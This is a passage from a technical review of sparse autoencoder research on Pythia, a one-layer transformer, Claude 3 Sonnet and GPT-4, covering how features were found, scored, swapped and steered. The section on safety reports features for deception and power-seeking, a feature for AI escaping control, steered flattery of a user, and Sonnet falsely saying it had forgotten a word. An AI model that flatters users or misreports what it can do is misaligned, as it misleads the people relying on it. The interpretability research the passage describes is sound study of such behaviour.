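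In the early layers, the learned features scored far higher than any of the alternatives, with ICA the best of the rest. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA had roughly caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the learned features scored barely higher than the alternatives. The available ICA software was slow, so the team ran it on only about 4 million activations, which put ICA at a disadvantage.

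The autoencoder's bias may also make the comparison with PCA and ICA unfair. The learned biases are negative in practice, so a learned feature, unlike a principal component, switches on only above some threshold, which removes a lot of weak, noisy activity. To correct for this, the team kept only the largest few PCA and ICA values for each activation, as many as the autoencoder used on average. This closed only a small part of the gap.

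Mixing high-activity and random fragments also distorts the score. Some coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout a fragment, for example one full of numbers. The description "numeric values" separates that fragment from random ones, which produces a good correlation even though the description doesn't explain the differences between tokens within the fragment. In the earlier post, this effect made the coordinates score as well as the learned features at layer 2, but the learned features scored higher when the two kinds of fragment were scored separately. In the paper, scores on random fragments alone were much lower for every method, but the learned features still did best, especially in the early layers.

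Later work with better sampling also found that learned features scored well above neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions on 100 active and 100 inactive examples per feature, with the active ones spread evenly from weak to strong.

The reason the advantage shrank in later layers is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well there, and also that the score may be a poor measure of later features. These features can be more complex, and some may be easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a learned feature like this in Gemma 2 9B, a larger open model. It makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. However, their scores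 were lower in the first few layers and then stayed level, so the decline in Pythia-70M may not be typical.

It is also unclear whether the scores reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. These autoencoders scored relatively low for Pythia-70M, which is mildly reassuring about the 2023 results, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models got larger.

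The scores provide little evidence about superposition, because dictionaries with half as many entries as the activations have dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, and a dictionary that small does not need overlapping directions. Larger dictionaries have the advantage of reconstructing the activations more accurately, with entries that are about as easy to describe.

### Swapping features between two sentences

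These scores concern what activates a learned feature. To test whether the features also affect the model's output, Cunningham and colleagues edited them during a simple task.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had studied this task, called indirect object identification, in the language model GPT-2 small. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands a drink to someone, and the model has to name that person. A simple way to get the right answer, "Mary", is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

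Cunningham and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one name. In the base sentence, Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the answer is "Bob". The target sentence has "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on the target sentence and saved the coefficients $\bar c_j$ of the learned features at one layer. They then ran the model on the base sentence and, at every token, moved a chosen set $F$ of coefficients to their values from the target sentence:

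$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j) f_j$$

The rest of the model ran as usual on the edited activation $x'$. The team compared the resulting predictions with those for the target sentence using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A search algorithm ranked the learned features by how much each swap helped on 50 examples, and the team swapped more and more of them in that order. They did the same with principal components.

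At layer 11, moving the predictions a given distance toward the target took fewer swaps and smaller changes to the activation with the learned features than with PCA. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity. According to the team's post on the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the edits also became more precise as the dictionaries became sparser.

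PCA does better at the other end of the curve. Swapping every principal component turns the base activation into exactly the target activation, so the divergence falls to zero. Swapping every learned feature does not. If $t$ is the target activation and hats mark the autoencoder's copies, the result is

$$x' = x + \hat t - \hat x = t + (x - \hat x) - (t - \hat t)$$

The edited activation therefore keeps the base sentence's reconstruction error instead of having the target's, so any information about "Bob" that the dictionary fails to capture remains. Dictionaries trained with a larger penalty reconstruct activations less accurately, so their curves level off at a higher divergence.

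PCA is a fairly weak baseline here, since it isn't designed to separate names. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a stronger one for the same task in GPT-2 small: directions computed from labels that gave the two names and their order in each sentence. Autoencoders found interpretable features for the task, but editing these features controlled the model's answers less well than editing the labelled directions. The autoencoders also tended to miss one of two relevant properties if the other was even slightly stronger. However, unlike autoencoders, labelled directions require the experimenter to know in advance which properties matter.

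Swapping also has a more basic limit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes how an edit can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. So although the swap experiment is good evidence that a few learned features carry much of the information about the name, it is weaker evidence that the model itself uses those features.

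### An apostrophe and a closing parenthesis

The paper also examines a few individual features more closely. One is active almost only on apostrophes, especially when its activity is strong, though its weaker activity includes other punctuation. By contrast, the residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes does so only near the top of its range, and responds to a mixture of other tokens below that.

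To see what the apostrophe feature does, the team ablated it by lowering the activation along its direction just far enough to switch it off. The largest effect was a drop in the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect from a feature that helps the model write "let's" or a possessive. The ablation also lowered the scores of about 12,000 other tokens, most of them very slightly.

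The feature responds to only some apostrophes. Other features in the dictionary respond to those in words like "I'll" and "don't", and one responds to the apostrophe after an O, as in "O'Brien". The team found the apostrophe feature by looking for the features most active on an apostrophe in a test sentence, where it ranked third. This feature and the ones the paper mentions for full stops, newlines and the word "the" are hand-picked examples, so they show that clean features exist in these dictionaries, but not how common they are. Features that respond to a single token are also the easiest to check. The team's post mentions others that respond to a whole context, such as medical text or German.

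The second case study is an attempt to trace a computation through the layers. It starts with a learned feature in layer 5, the last layer of Pythia-70M, that is active on text inside parentheses. The feature's direction corresponds to a prediction of the next token, in which the highest-ranked tokens are all variants of the closing parenthesis.

The team collected 20 passages in which this feature was active at half its maximum or more. They reran the model on these passages, ablating one layer 4 feature at a time, and ranked them by how much the parenthesis feature's activity dropped. They kept the top three and repeated the procedure for each, going back layer by layer to build a tree of causes. People labelled the features in the tree by hand and found some for things that come before a closing parenthesis, including dates, acronyms and certain phrases. Many of the features in successive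 layers had similar meanings and pointed in similar directions, as one might expect, since each layer only adds to the residual stream.

The tree is based on interventions, so it is better evidence of causation than a list of features that are active together. But it keeps only three causes at each step and covers only passages where the parenthesis feature is strongly active. Removing features one at a time can also miss a cause if another feature has the same effect. The team also tried to find the connections directly from the model's weights, by passing a layer 4 direction through the MLP layer and looking for similar directions in layer 5, but found no meaningful matches.

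*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found another weakness of ablation rankings in several models, including three larger Pythia models. In autoencoders that use a fixed number of active features, the features whose ablation did the most damage were mostly absent from a second training run. This happened because each run combined different features to reconstruct a single direction with very large activations. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty did not have this problem, so it probably doesn't affect the parenthesis tree.

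Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the tree into a general method for mapping which learned features cause a given behaviour. They used it to find the features a classifier relied on, and ablating those that a person judged irrelevant to its task made the classifier generalise better.

### What the dictionaries missed

A sparse autoencoder's copy of an activation can be close to the original and still lack information the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their copies and running the rest of the model. Its perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the model's average prediction loss, so a perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The rise to 40 adds about 0.47 to the loss, which means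 that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on average, by a factor of 1.6.

This is a large loss from replacing a single layer, and it means later layers depend on information that the copy distorts or leaves out. Shrinkage may cause some of the damage, although Wright and Sharkey's later correction for it undid only about a quarter of the damage in the same model. Replacing activations and measuring the model's loss became a common test. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an autoencoder with some reconstruction error may be failing on the features that matter most for behaviour.

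In a section titled "Did We Find All the Features?", the team's post answers "No." In preliminary results on GPT-2 small, training the autoencoder partly to preserve the model's outputs reduced the rise in perplexity to 2.6. The post suggests that either better training would close the remaining gap, or some features are not directions and no dictionary of this kind can represent them. It adds that the gap might also keep shrinking without ever closing, for example if every thousand extra features halved it.

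The team hoped that if researchers had a full list of a model's features and could explain its computations in terms of them, they might eventually be able to guarantee that the model would not, for example, deceive people. A dictionary that leaves out part of what the model uses can't support such a guarantee.

There was also no obvious way to choose the right dictionary. In Pythia, the reconstruction error rose smoothly as the number of active features fell, without the sudden jump that had helped identify a good setting on the artificial data of 2022. Cunningham and colleagues take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the activations into sparse features, though they say confirming it would take many more experiments. A smooth curve could also arise if the model has a definite set of features that range gradually from important to trivial. Either way, the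 experimenter has to choose the penalty, and different penalties give different dictionaries.

The method worked worst on MLP layers. Many learned features there were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many entries as the layer has neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score. That left fewer active features than neurons, so the dictionary could not show whether the layer stores more features than it has neurons. Only the early layers had mostly active features. In the residual stream, dictionaries could grow to at least four times the number of dimensions before features started to die.

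On the artificial data, dead features had indicated an oversized dictionary or an excessive penalty. In the MLP layers, many features died even without a sparsity penalty, so the main cause there was a failure of training. The team suspected that the MLP's nonlinear function was responsible, because it leaves much of the activation space unused and a learned feature can easily get stuck pointing at an empty region. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more features alive, and the team planned to restart the dead ones during training. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic were meanwhile working on the same problem in their one-layer transformer.

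## Features found in a one-layer transformer, 2023

So many learned features became inactive in Pythia's MLP layers that the dictionaries could not show whether a layer stores more features than it has neurons. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic largely solved this problem by using a much smaller language model and far more data. They obtained about 3,600 working features from a layer of 512 neurons and tested how these features affect the model's output.

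### Why the model was so small

The model has one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues call it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Researchers could already analyse one-layer transformers that had only attention, but their approach didn't work on models that also had an MLP layer.

A model this small probably has fewer features than a large one, so the team hoped that a dictionary that took little compute to train might cover them all. The model itself also needed little compute, so they could train it for a very long time, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, which they guessed would give cleaner representations.

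The third advantage is that a learned feature's effect on the output is easy to analyse. After the MLP layer, the model only rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by one matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Making a feature more active therefore changes the logits in nearly fixed proportions. Researchers can calculate these proportions, called the feature's logit weights, directly from the model's weights.

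The one-layer model's output depends almost linearly on its MLP activations, so directions are natural units in it, and the team admit that their results are less likely to carry over to deeper models. In a deep network, a feature may matter only because later layers compute with it, and an experiment on a one-layer model can't test whether autoencoders find such features. The team took some reassurance from the Pythia work, which had found interpretable directions in models with several layers.

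### Training and resampling

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion MLP activations, at least 160 times as many as were used for the Pythia dictionaries, and used each activation only once. They thought more data made the learned features sharper and easier to interpret. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and they did most of their analysis on one with 4,096.

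The encoder and decoder have separate weights, and the autoencoder subtracts a learned bias $b_d$ from the activation at the start and adds it back at the end:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Separate encoder and decoder weights turned out to be useful. When two learned features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were less similar, which helps the encoder distinguish them.

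Resampling restarts dead features using activations on which the autoencoder has a high loss. The team did this four times in a run of a million steps, once every 25,000 steps up to step 100,000. Each time, they identified the features that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss on that activation.

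The team scaled the chosen activation to length 1 and used it as the dead feature's new direction. They gave the new encoder weights the same direction, but only a fifth of the average length of those of live features, and reset the encoder bias to zero. The restarted feature should therefore be weakly active on inputs like the chosen one, so gradient descent can adjust it again without disturbing the rest of the dictionary much. The procedure still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if the team used it too often.

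Only 168 of the dictionary's 4,096 learned features never activated on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of these rare features made sense, and the team thinks they are a side effect of training, so it left both groups out of its analysis. That left 3,636 features, about seven for every neuron.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and confirmed the core results in a comment published with the paper. But more than half of the features in that replication were very rare, by a looser definition of activating on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction. Nanda found the same direction after training again from a different random start, but could not work out what it meant.

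### Could the autoencoder's own units be polysemantic?

An autoencoder's middle layer is also made of neurons, which could be polysemantic too. In the earlier example with four mutually exclusive features, A to D, a single on-off neuron had a lower loss when it fired for both A and B than when it fired for A alone, even without superposition.

That calculation used the training loss of language models, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Autoencoders train on squared error, which Bricken and colleagues expect to avoid the problem. To check this in the same example, suppose the neuron has to reproduce a vector with a 1 for the feature that is present and a 0 for each of the other three.

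If the neuron fires for A alone, the copy is exact a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the best copy has $\frac{1}{3}$ in each of the other three positions, so its squared error is $(\frac{2}{3})^2 + 2(\frac{1}{3})^2 = \frac{2}{3}$. The average squared error is $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{2}$. If the neuron fires for A or B, the best copy always has $\frac{1}{2}$ in two positions, and its squared error is $(\frac{1}{2})^2 + (\frac{1}{2})^2 = \frac{1}{2}$.

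Squared error is the same for both options here, so it gives no reason to prefer the polysemantic neuron or the alternative. The L1 penalty can favor blends of features that occur together, as it did with "animal" and "dog". Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether the learned features are monosemantic.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues began with four learned features that respond to kinds of text a computer can easily recognise. One responds to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use, and another to Hebrew script. The other two respond to DNA sequences written as strings of A, C, G and T, and to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and two symbols. The team acknowledge that they picked these features because they are easy to analyse.

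To test the Arabic feature, they needed a measure of how Arabic a piece of text $s$ is. They used the logarithm of this ratio:

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the ratio for text written entirely in Arabic characters is 1/0.0013, or about 770. For text that includes any other character, the team set the numerator to nearly zero.

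By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active are Arabic, over 600 times the share in the data as a whole. The figure is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activity is above 5. Some of the weak activity is probably correct, because the measure counts spaces and punctuation inside Arabic text as non-Arabic. Some may reflect the one-layer model's uncertainty about the text. The dictionary may also be too small, so that features with no entry of their own show up as weak activity in other entries. Weak activity matters less than strong activity, since a feature's effect on the output grows with its activity.

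The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature usually responds only to the second, and a different feature responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the script measure was 0.74, which is high given that several other features also respond to Arabic text.

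These results could all hold even if the model didn't use the feature. An autoencoder trains on activations, so it might learn a pattern that is present in the text but doesn't affect the model's predictions. The feature's effects on the output are a good independent check because the autoencoder's training never uses them.

The feature's logit weights are close to zero for most tokens. A small, separate group of tokens with high weights consists mainly of Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them. When the team ablated the feature on Arabic passages, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Its predictions improved only for punctuation that other scripts also use. The team then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model continued the text in Arabic script. This shows that the feature can cause Arabic output, but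 the ablation is better evidence of its normal effect, because the second experiment forced the feature to an extreme value in an unrelated context.

No single neuron matches the Arabic-script feature. Among the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron, the team found Arabic script only once. The feature's direction has components of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. Such a mixture makes sense under superposition, because a passage is rarely in two languages, so the languages seldom interfere with each other. In Nanda's replication, too, 92% of the learned features were spread over many neurons, and only 4% aligned with a single neuron.

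The team also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, and gave it its own autoencoder. One of this autoencoder's features responds to Arabic script, and its activity correlates at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature. The other three hand-picked features also have close counterparts.

| Learned feature | Correlation with the computed measure | Correlation with its counterpart |
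|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low value for base64 seems to be mostly due to the measure, which also counts hexadecimal strings. These strings use the digits and the letters A to F, and they have their own learned feature.

The logit weights of the two Arabic features are much less similar, with a correlation of only 0.23. Both features raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens look like unrelated noise. In an extreme case, two features respond to abbreviations of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations and predict the full stop that comes next. Their activities correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token on which both have a large effect.

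Bricken and colleagues suggest that superposition causes this noise. A direction that overlaps with other features has small side effects on irrelevant tokens, and these do little harm if the tokens were already very unlikely. When the team counted only the effects on the tokens that came next, features active on the same text were also mostly useful for the same predictions.

### How interpretable is a typical feature?

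To check whether the other features were as clear, team member Adam Jermyn rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The team divided each unit's range of activity into equal bands and showed him examples from all of them, not only the strongest. Jermyn formed one hypothesis per unit, then scored how well it fitted the examples in each band. The total score, out of 14, also covered how specific the hypothesis was and whether it matched the logit weights.

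The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, so Jermyn could not even guess what the typical neuron represented. The gap is large, but it comes from 162 features and neurons rated only by Jermyn, an author of the paper. The ratings were also lower for weak activity. Some features fitted their descriptions only in the top 60% of their range, which could mean that their directions are slightly wrong.

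Features also scored higher than neurons on the automated test from the Pythia work, this time with Claude writing the descriptions and with examples from the full range of activity. Bricken and colleagues then tested effects on the output by giving Claude a feature's description and a list of tokens, half with high logit weights and half chosen at random, and asking which ones the feature should make more likely. Claude had not seen any of these tokens when it wrote the description. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions were based partly on what activates a feature, so this is decent evidence that a feature's effects are usually consistent with its causes.

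The typical feature also has a counterpart in the second transformer, though the match is less close than for the Arabic feature. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is the easiest version of the test, because the two transformers had the same design and training data. The team point out that some of their features, including the one for base64, resemble neurons that researchers had found in other models.

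### The control with shuffled weights

Activations reflect the text as well as the model, so a clear feature might come entirely from the text. To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues randomly rearranged the entries within each weight matrix of the trained transformer. The scrambled model had the same weight values but no longer did anything useful. They then trained an autoencoder on its activations.

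Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. Even a scrambled network produces similar activations each time it processes the same token, so an autoencoder can find these features even if the network has learned nothing. The other features responded to odd subsets of broad contexts such as computer code, and the team could not make sense of them.

The automated score nevertheless had a higher median for the scrambled model than for the trained one. The scrambled model had more features that responded to only one token, such as "file", and these are trivial to describe. Among features that responded to more than one token, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the scrambled model scored about the same as polysemantic neurons.

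Human raters favored the trained model, partly because they considered the output. In the test with output tokens, the scrambled model scored 50%, the same as guessing, as expected with random output weights. The control therefore supports the claim that training creates features beyond those in the text. It also shows that a high automated score can't establish this, as Heap and colleagues later showed for Pythia.

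### How much of the layer the features explain

Even a dictionary full of clear features may leave out much of what a layer does. Bricken and colleagues measured this with a number that later papers call the loss recovered. Let $L$ be the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{copy}}$ the loss when the autoencoder's copies replace the MLP activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when zeros replace them. The fraction recovered is

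$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{copy}} - L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}$$

It was 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% for the largest one, with 131,072.

The team considers these percentages overestimates. One reason is that setting the whole MLP layer to zero is an especially harsh baseline. The rest of the model has learned to work with that layer, so removing it probably does more damage than the layer's real contribution would account for. In an invented example, if the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 5.0 and the loss with copies is 3.42, the copies recover 79% of the loss. If a model trained from the start without an MLP layer had a loss of 3.8, the copies would recover only 48% against that baseline. In informal experiments, the team found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

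The remaining 21% may also be much harder to explain than the first 79%. The team expect there to be many rare features that each contribute very little, so each further percentage point would need more features than the last.

The number also measures only how well the autoencoder copies the activations, not how well people understand the features. One could test the descriptions directly by having a language model predict every feature's activity from its description, then running the transformer on those predictions. The team estimated that doing this for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

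### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that one feature in a small dictionary often corresponded to several more specific features in a larger one. They called this feature splitting. For example, the dictionary with 512 entries has one feature for base64, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 entries has three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

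One of the three features responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. Both predict more base64, but the digit feature gives much lower scores to further digits. This is because the tokenizer normally combines two neighbouring digits into a single token, so the token after a lone digit is unlikely to start with a digit.

The third feature puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that stands for six spaces. They decoded the strings that activated each feature most strongly and found that only the third feature's strings contained ordinary readable text. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, so finding it is a good argument for a method that doesn't need a list of concepts in advance.

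Splitting also changes what the features predict. One feature in the smallest dictionary responds to "the" in mathematical writing and raises the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 entries, a feature for "the" in machine learning raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra raises those of "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". Features can also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits do not form a simple tree.

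The team conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features. Many of these would form tight clusters of similar directions, because they have similar effects on the output, and a smaller dictionary would merge each cluster into one feature. If so, choosing the right dictionary size matters less than it seemed to in 2022. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* compares the size to a knob that sets the resolution.

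The coarse features of a small dictionary can be useful. In the 512-entry dictionary, one feature responds to words in capitals and predicts an underscore, and another responds to underscores and predicts more capitals. When the two alternate, they can produce names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, which are common in computer code. A larger dictionary would split each of them into narrower features, making the pattern harder to see.

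But the sparsity penalty could also produce splitting by itself. If a model has one direction for "the" and another for physics, a single dictionary entry for the combination lowers the penalty, as with "animal" and "dog". Bricken and colleagues recognise this but think that at least some of the combined features are real. With separate directions, the model could only add the scores of words that follow "the" to the scores of words common in physics. A combined direction would let it make sharper predictions of the words that follow "the" in physics.

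Later work partly supports both views. In a toy task with known features, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the number of learned features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but only if the penalty was strong enough. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that only a third of the features in a doubled dictionary represent new concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* leaves open whether splitting reflects the model's structure or merely improves the dictionary's loss.

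"Towards Monosemanticity" also describes an alternative to the conjecture. Some features may form a continuous range, like the shades between two colours, instead of a set of separate directions. Larger dictionaries could then keep splitting them without ever reaching a final list.

Larger dictionaries kept finding more features in the one-layer model, including rarer ones, contrary to the hope that a dictionary needing little compute could cover everything in a model this small. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 entries per neuron would need an autoencoder with about 20 billion weights. The autoencoder might also need a large share of the original training text to find the rare features, so Bricken and colleagues thought that training it could take more compute than training the language model had. Anthropic nevertheless said that the main obstacle was now "engineering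 rather than science", and set out to apply the method to its larger models.

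## Larger autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, 2024

Bricken and colleagues had shown that sparse autoencoders worked on a one-layer transformer, but nobody knew whether they would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model Anthropic had released in March. OpenAI published a dictionary of features for GPT-4 in June. Both teams got many interpretable features but found that their dictionaries were far from complete.

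### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain the most abstract features.

The team used a standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty, but multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its dictionary direction rather than holding every direction at length 1. Both methods stop the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

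| Learned features | Dead | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The team counted a feature as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of the dead features may be very rare. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

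Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. The team looked for features representing individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with each word's frequency in the training text. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

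Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary can sometimes represent a concept without a dedicated feature by combining others. For example, features for large non-capital cities and for New York state would together identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

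### Abstract features and the Golden Gate Bridge

The features in the one-layer model mostly concerned scripts, tokens and broad topics, but some of Sonnet's are much more abstract. One is active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Sonnet continued a correct program with an invented error message when the team set this feature to three times its highest observed value. When they set it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, Sonnet predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

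The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team gave Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese and Greek, and this feature was the most active in each. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the team held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

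This is good evidence about the feature's strong activity, but most of its activity is weak. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 examples fitted the description, and the fit got worse as the activity fell. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by this rating, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activity has the most influence on the output, and that weak activity often has some connection to the bridge, such as another San Francisco landmark. Both points seem partly right. "Golden Gate Bridge" describes what the feature does when it is strongly active, but doesn't cover everything that activates it.

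Steering at ten times the maximum is also weak evidence of how the model normally operates. Ablation is better for that, and the researchers used it on a question that takes several steps to answer, about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured how much each active feature raised the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so it would have been easy to miss in a list ranked by activation. When the question was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

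### What the team claimed about safety

Templeton and colleagues claim that some of the features concern deception, flattery, power-seeking, biological weapons or insecure code, that a short search can find them, and that changing them changes the model's behaviour in the expected direction. For example, they told Sonnet that they had come up with the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that the saying was old. When they held a feature for flattering praise at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the user an unmatched genius.

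In another test, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in its context. A feature for inner conflict, which nobody had picked in advance as relevant to honesty, was active just before the reply. When the team raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and said that it couldn't forget it.

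The team say many of these features could plausibly be useful for safety, but they explicitly do not claim that any are. They also don't think the features' existence should change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. A model trained on a large share of human writing has been trained on text about lies and killer robots, and needs some way to represent them. When the team asked Sonnet about itself, one of the active features stood for AI escaping human control. They warn that this doesn't imply malicious goals, since the same feature might be active when the model explains that it is harmless. They think it is more useful to ask when such features become active, which the paper mostly leaves open.

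It is also unclear whether steering needs an autoencoder. A simpler method computes a direction by subtracting the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. The team tried this with the few examples they had used to find their features, and most of the resulting directions failed to steer the model as intended. But Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in a later benchmark, which tested making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, directions computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and directions computed from learned features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

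### TopK and the dictionary for GPT-4

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes how the OpenAI team trained 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. They dropped the L1 penalty and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

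The training loss is then just the squared reconstruction error. The experimenter chooses the number of active features directly, instead of trying different penalties until the number is roughly right.

Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with as many as 90% in some of the team's runs without precautions. To reduce the number of dead features, the team initialized each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead features to reproduce the error left by the live ones. The loss term gives a gradient to features that would otherwise never change.

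The team also fitted a formula for the error of fully trained autoencoders on GPT-4, with $n$ learned features and $k$ active ones. The error $L$ is the share of the activations' variance that the copy fails to explain:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term doesn't contain $n$, so a larger dictionary can't reduce it. With 32 active features, it is about 0.20. The first term falls from 0.22 with 131,072 features to 0.10 with 16 million, and halving it again would take about 70 times as many features. If the formula holds for larger dictionaries, about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained no matter how many features were added. The team suggests that the activations may contain another kind of structure, or noise.

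The team also measured how the missing part affects the model's predictions. The largest autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the whole residual stream to zero, but this measure understates the damage because zeroing the residual stream destroys the model. The team therefore converted the loss into training compute. When reconstructions replaced the activations at a single layer, GPT-4's loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

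When the team looked at random examples instead of the strongest ones, they found that many features, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

### How newer encoders avoid shrinkage

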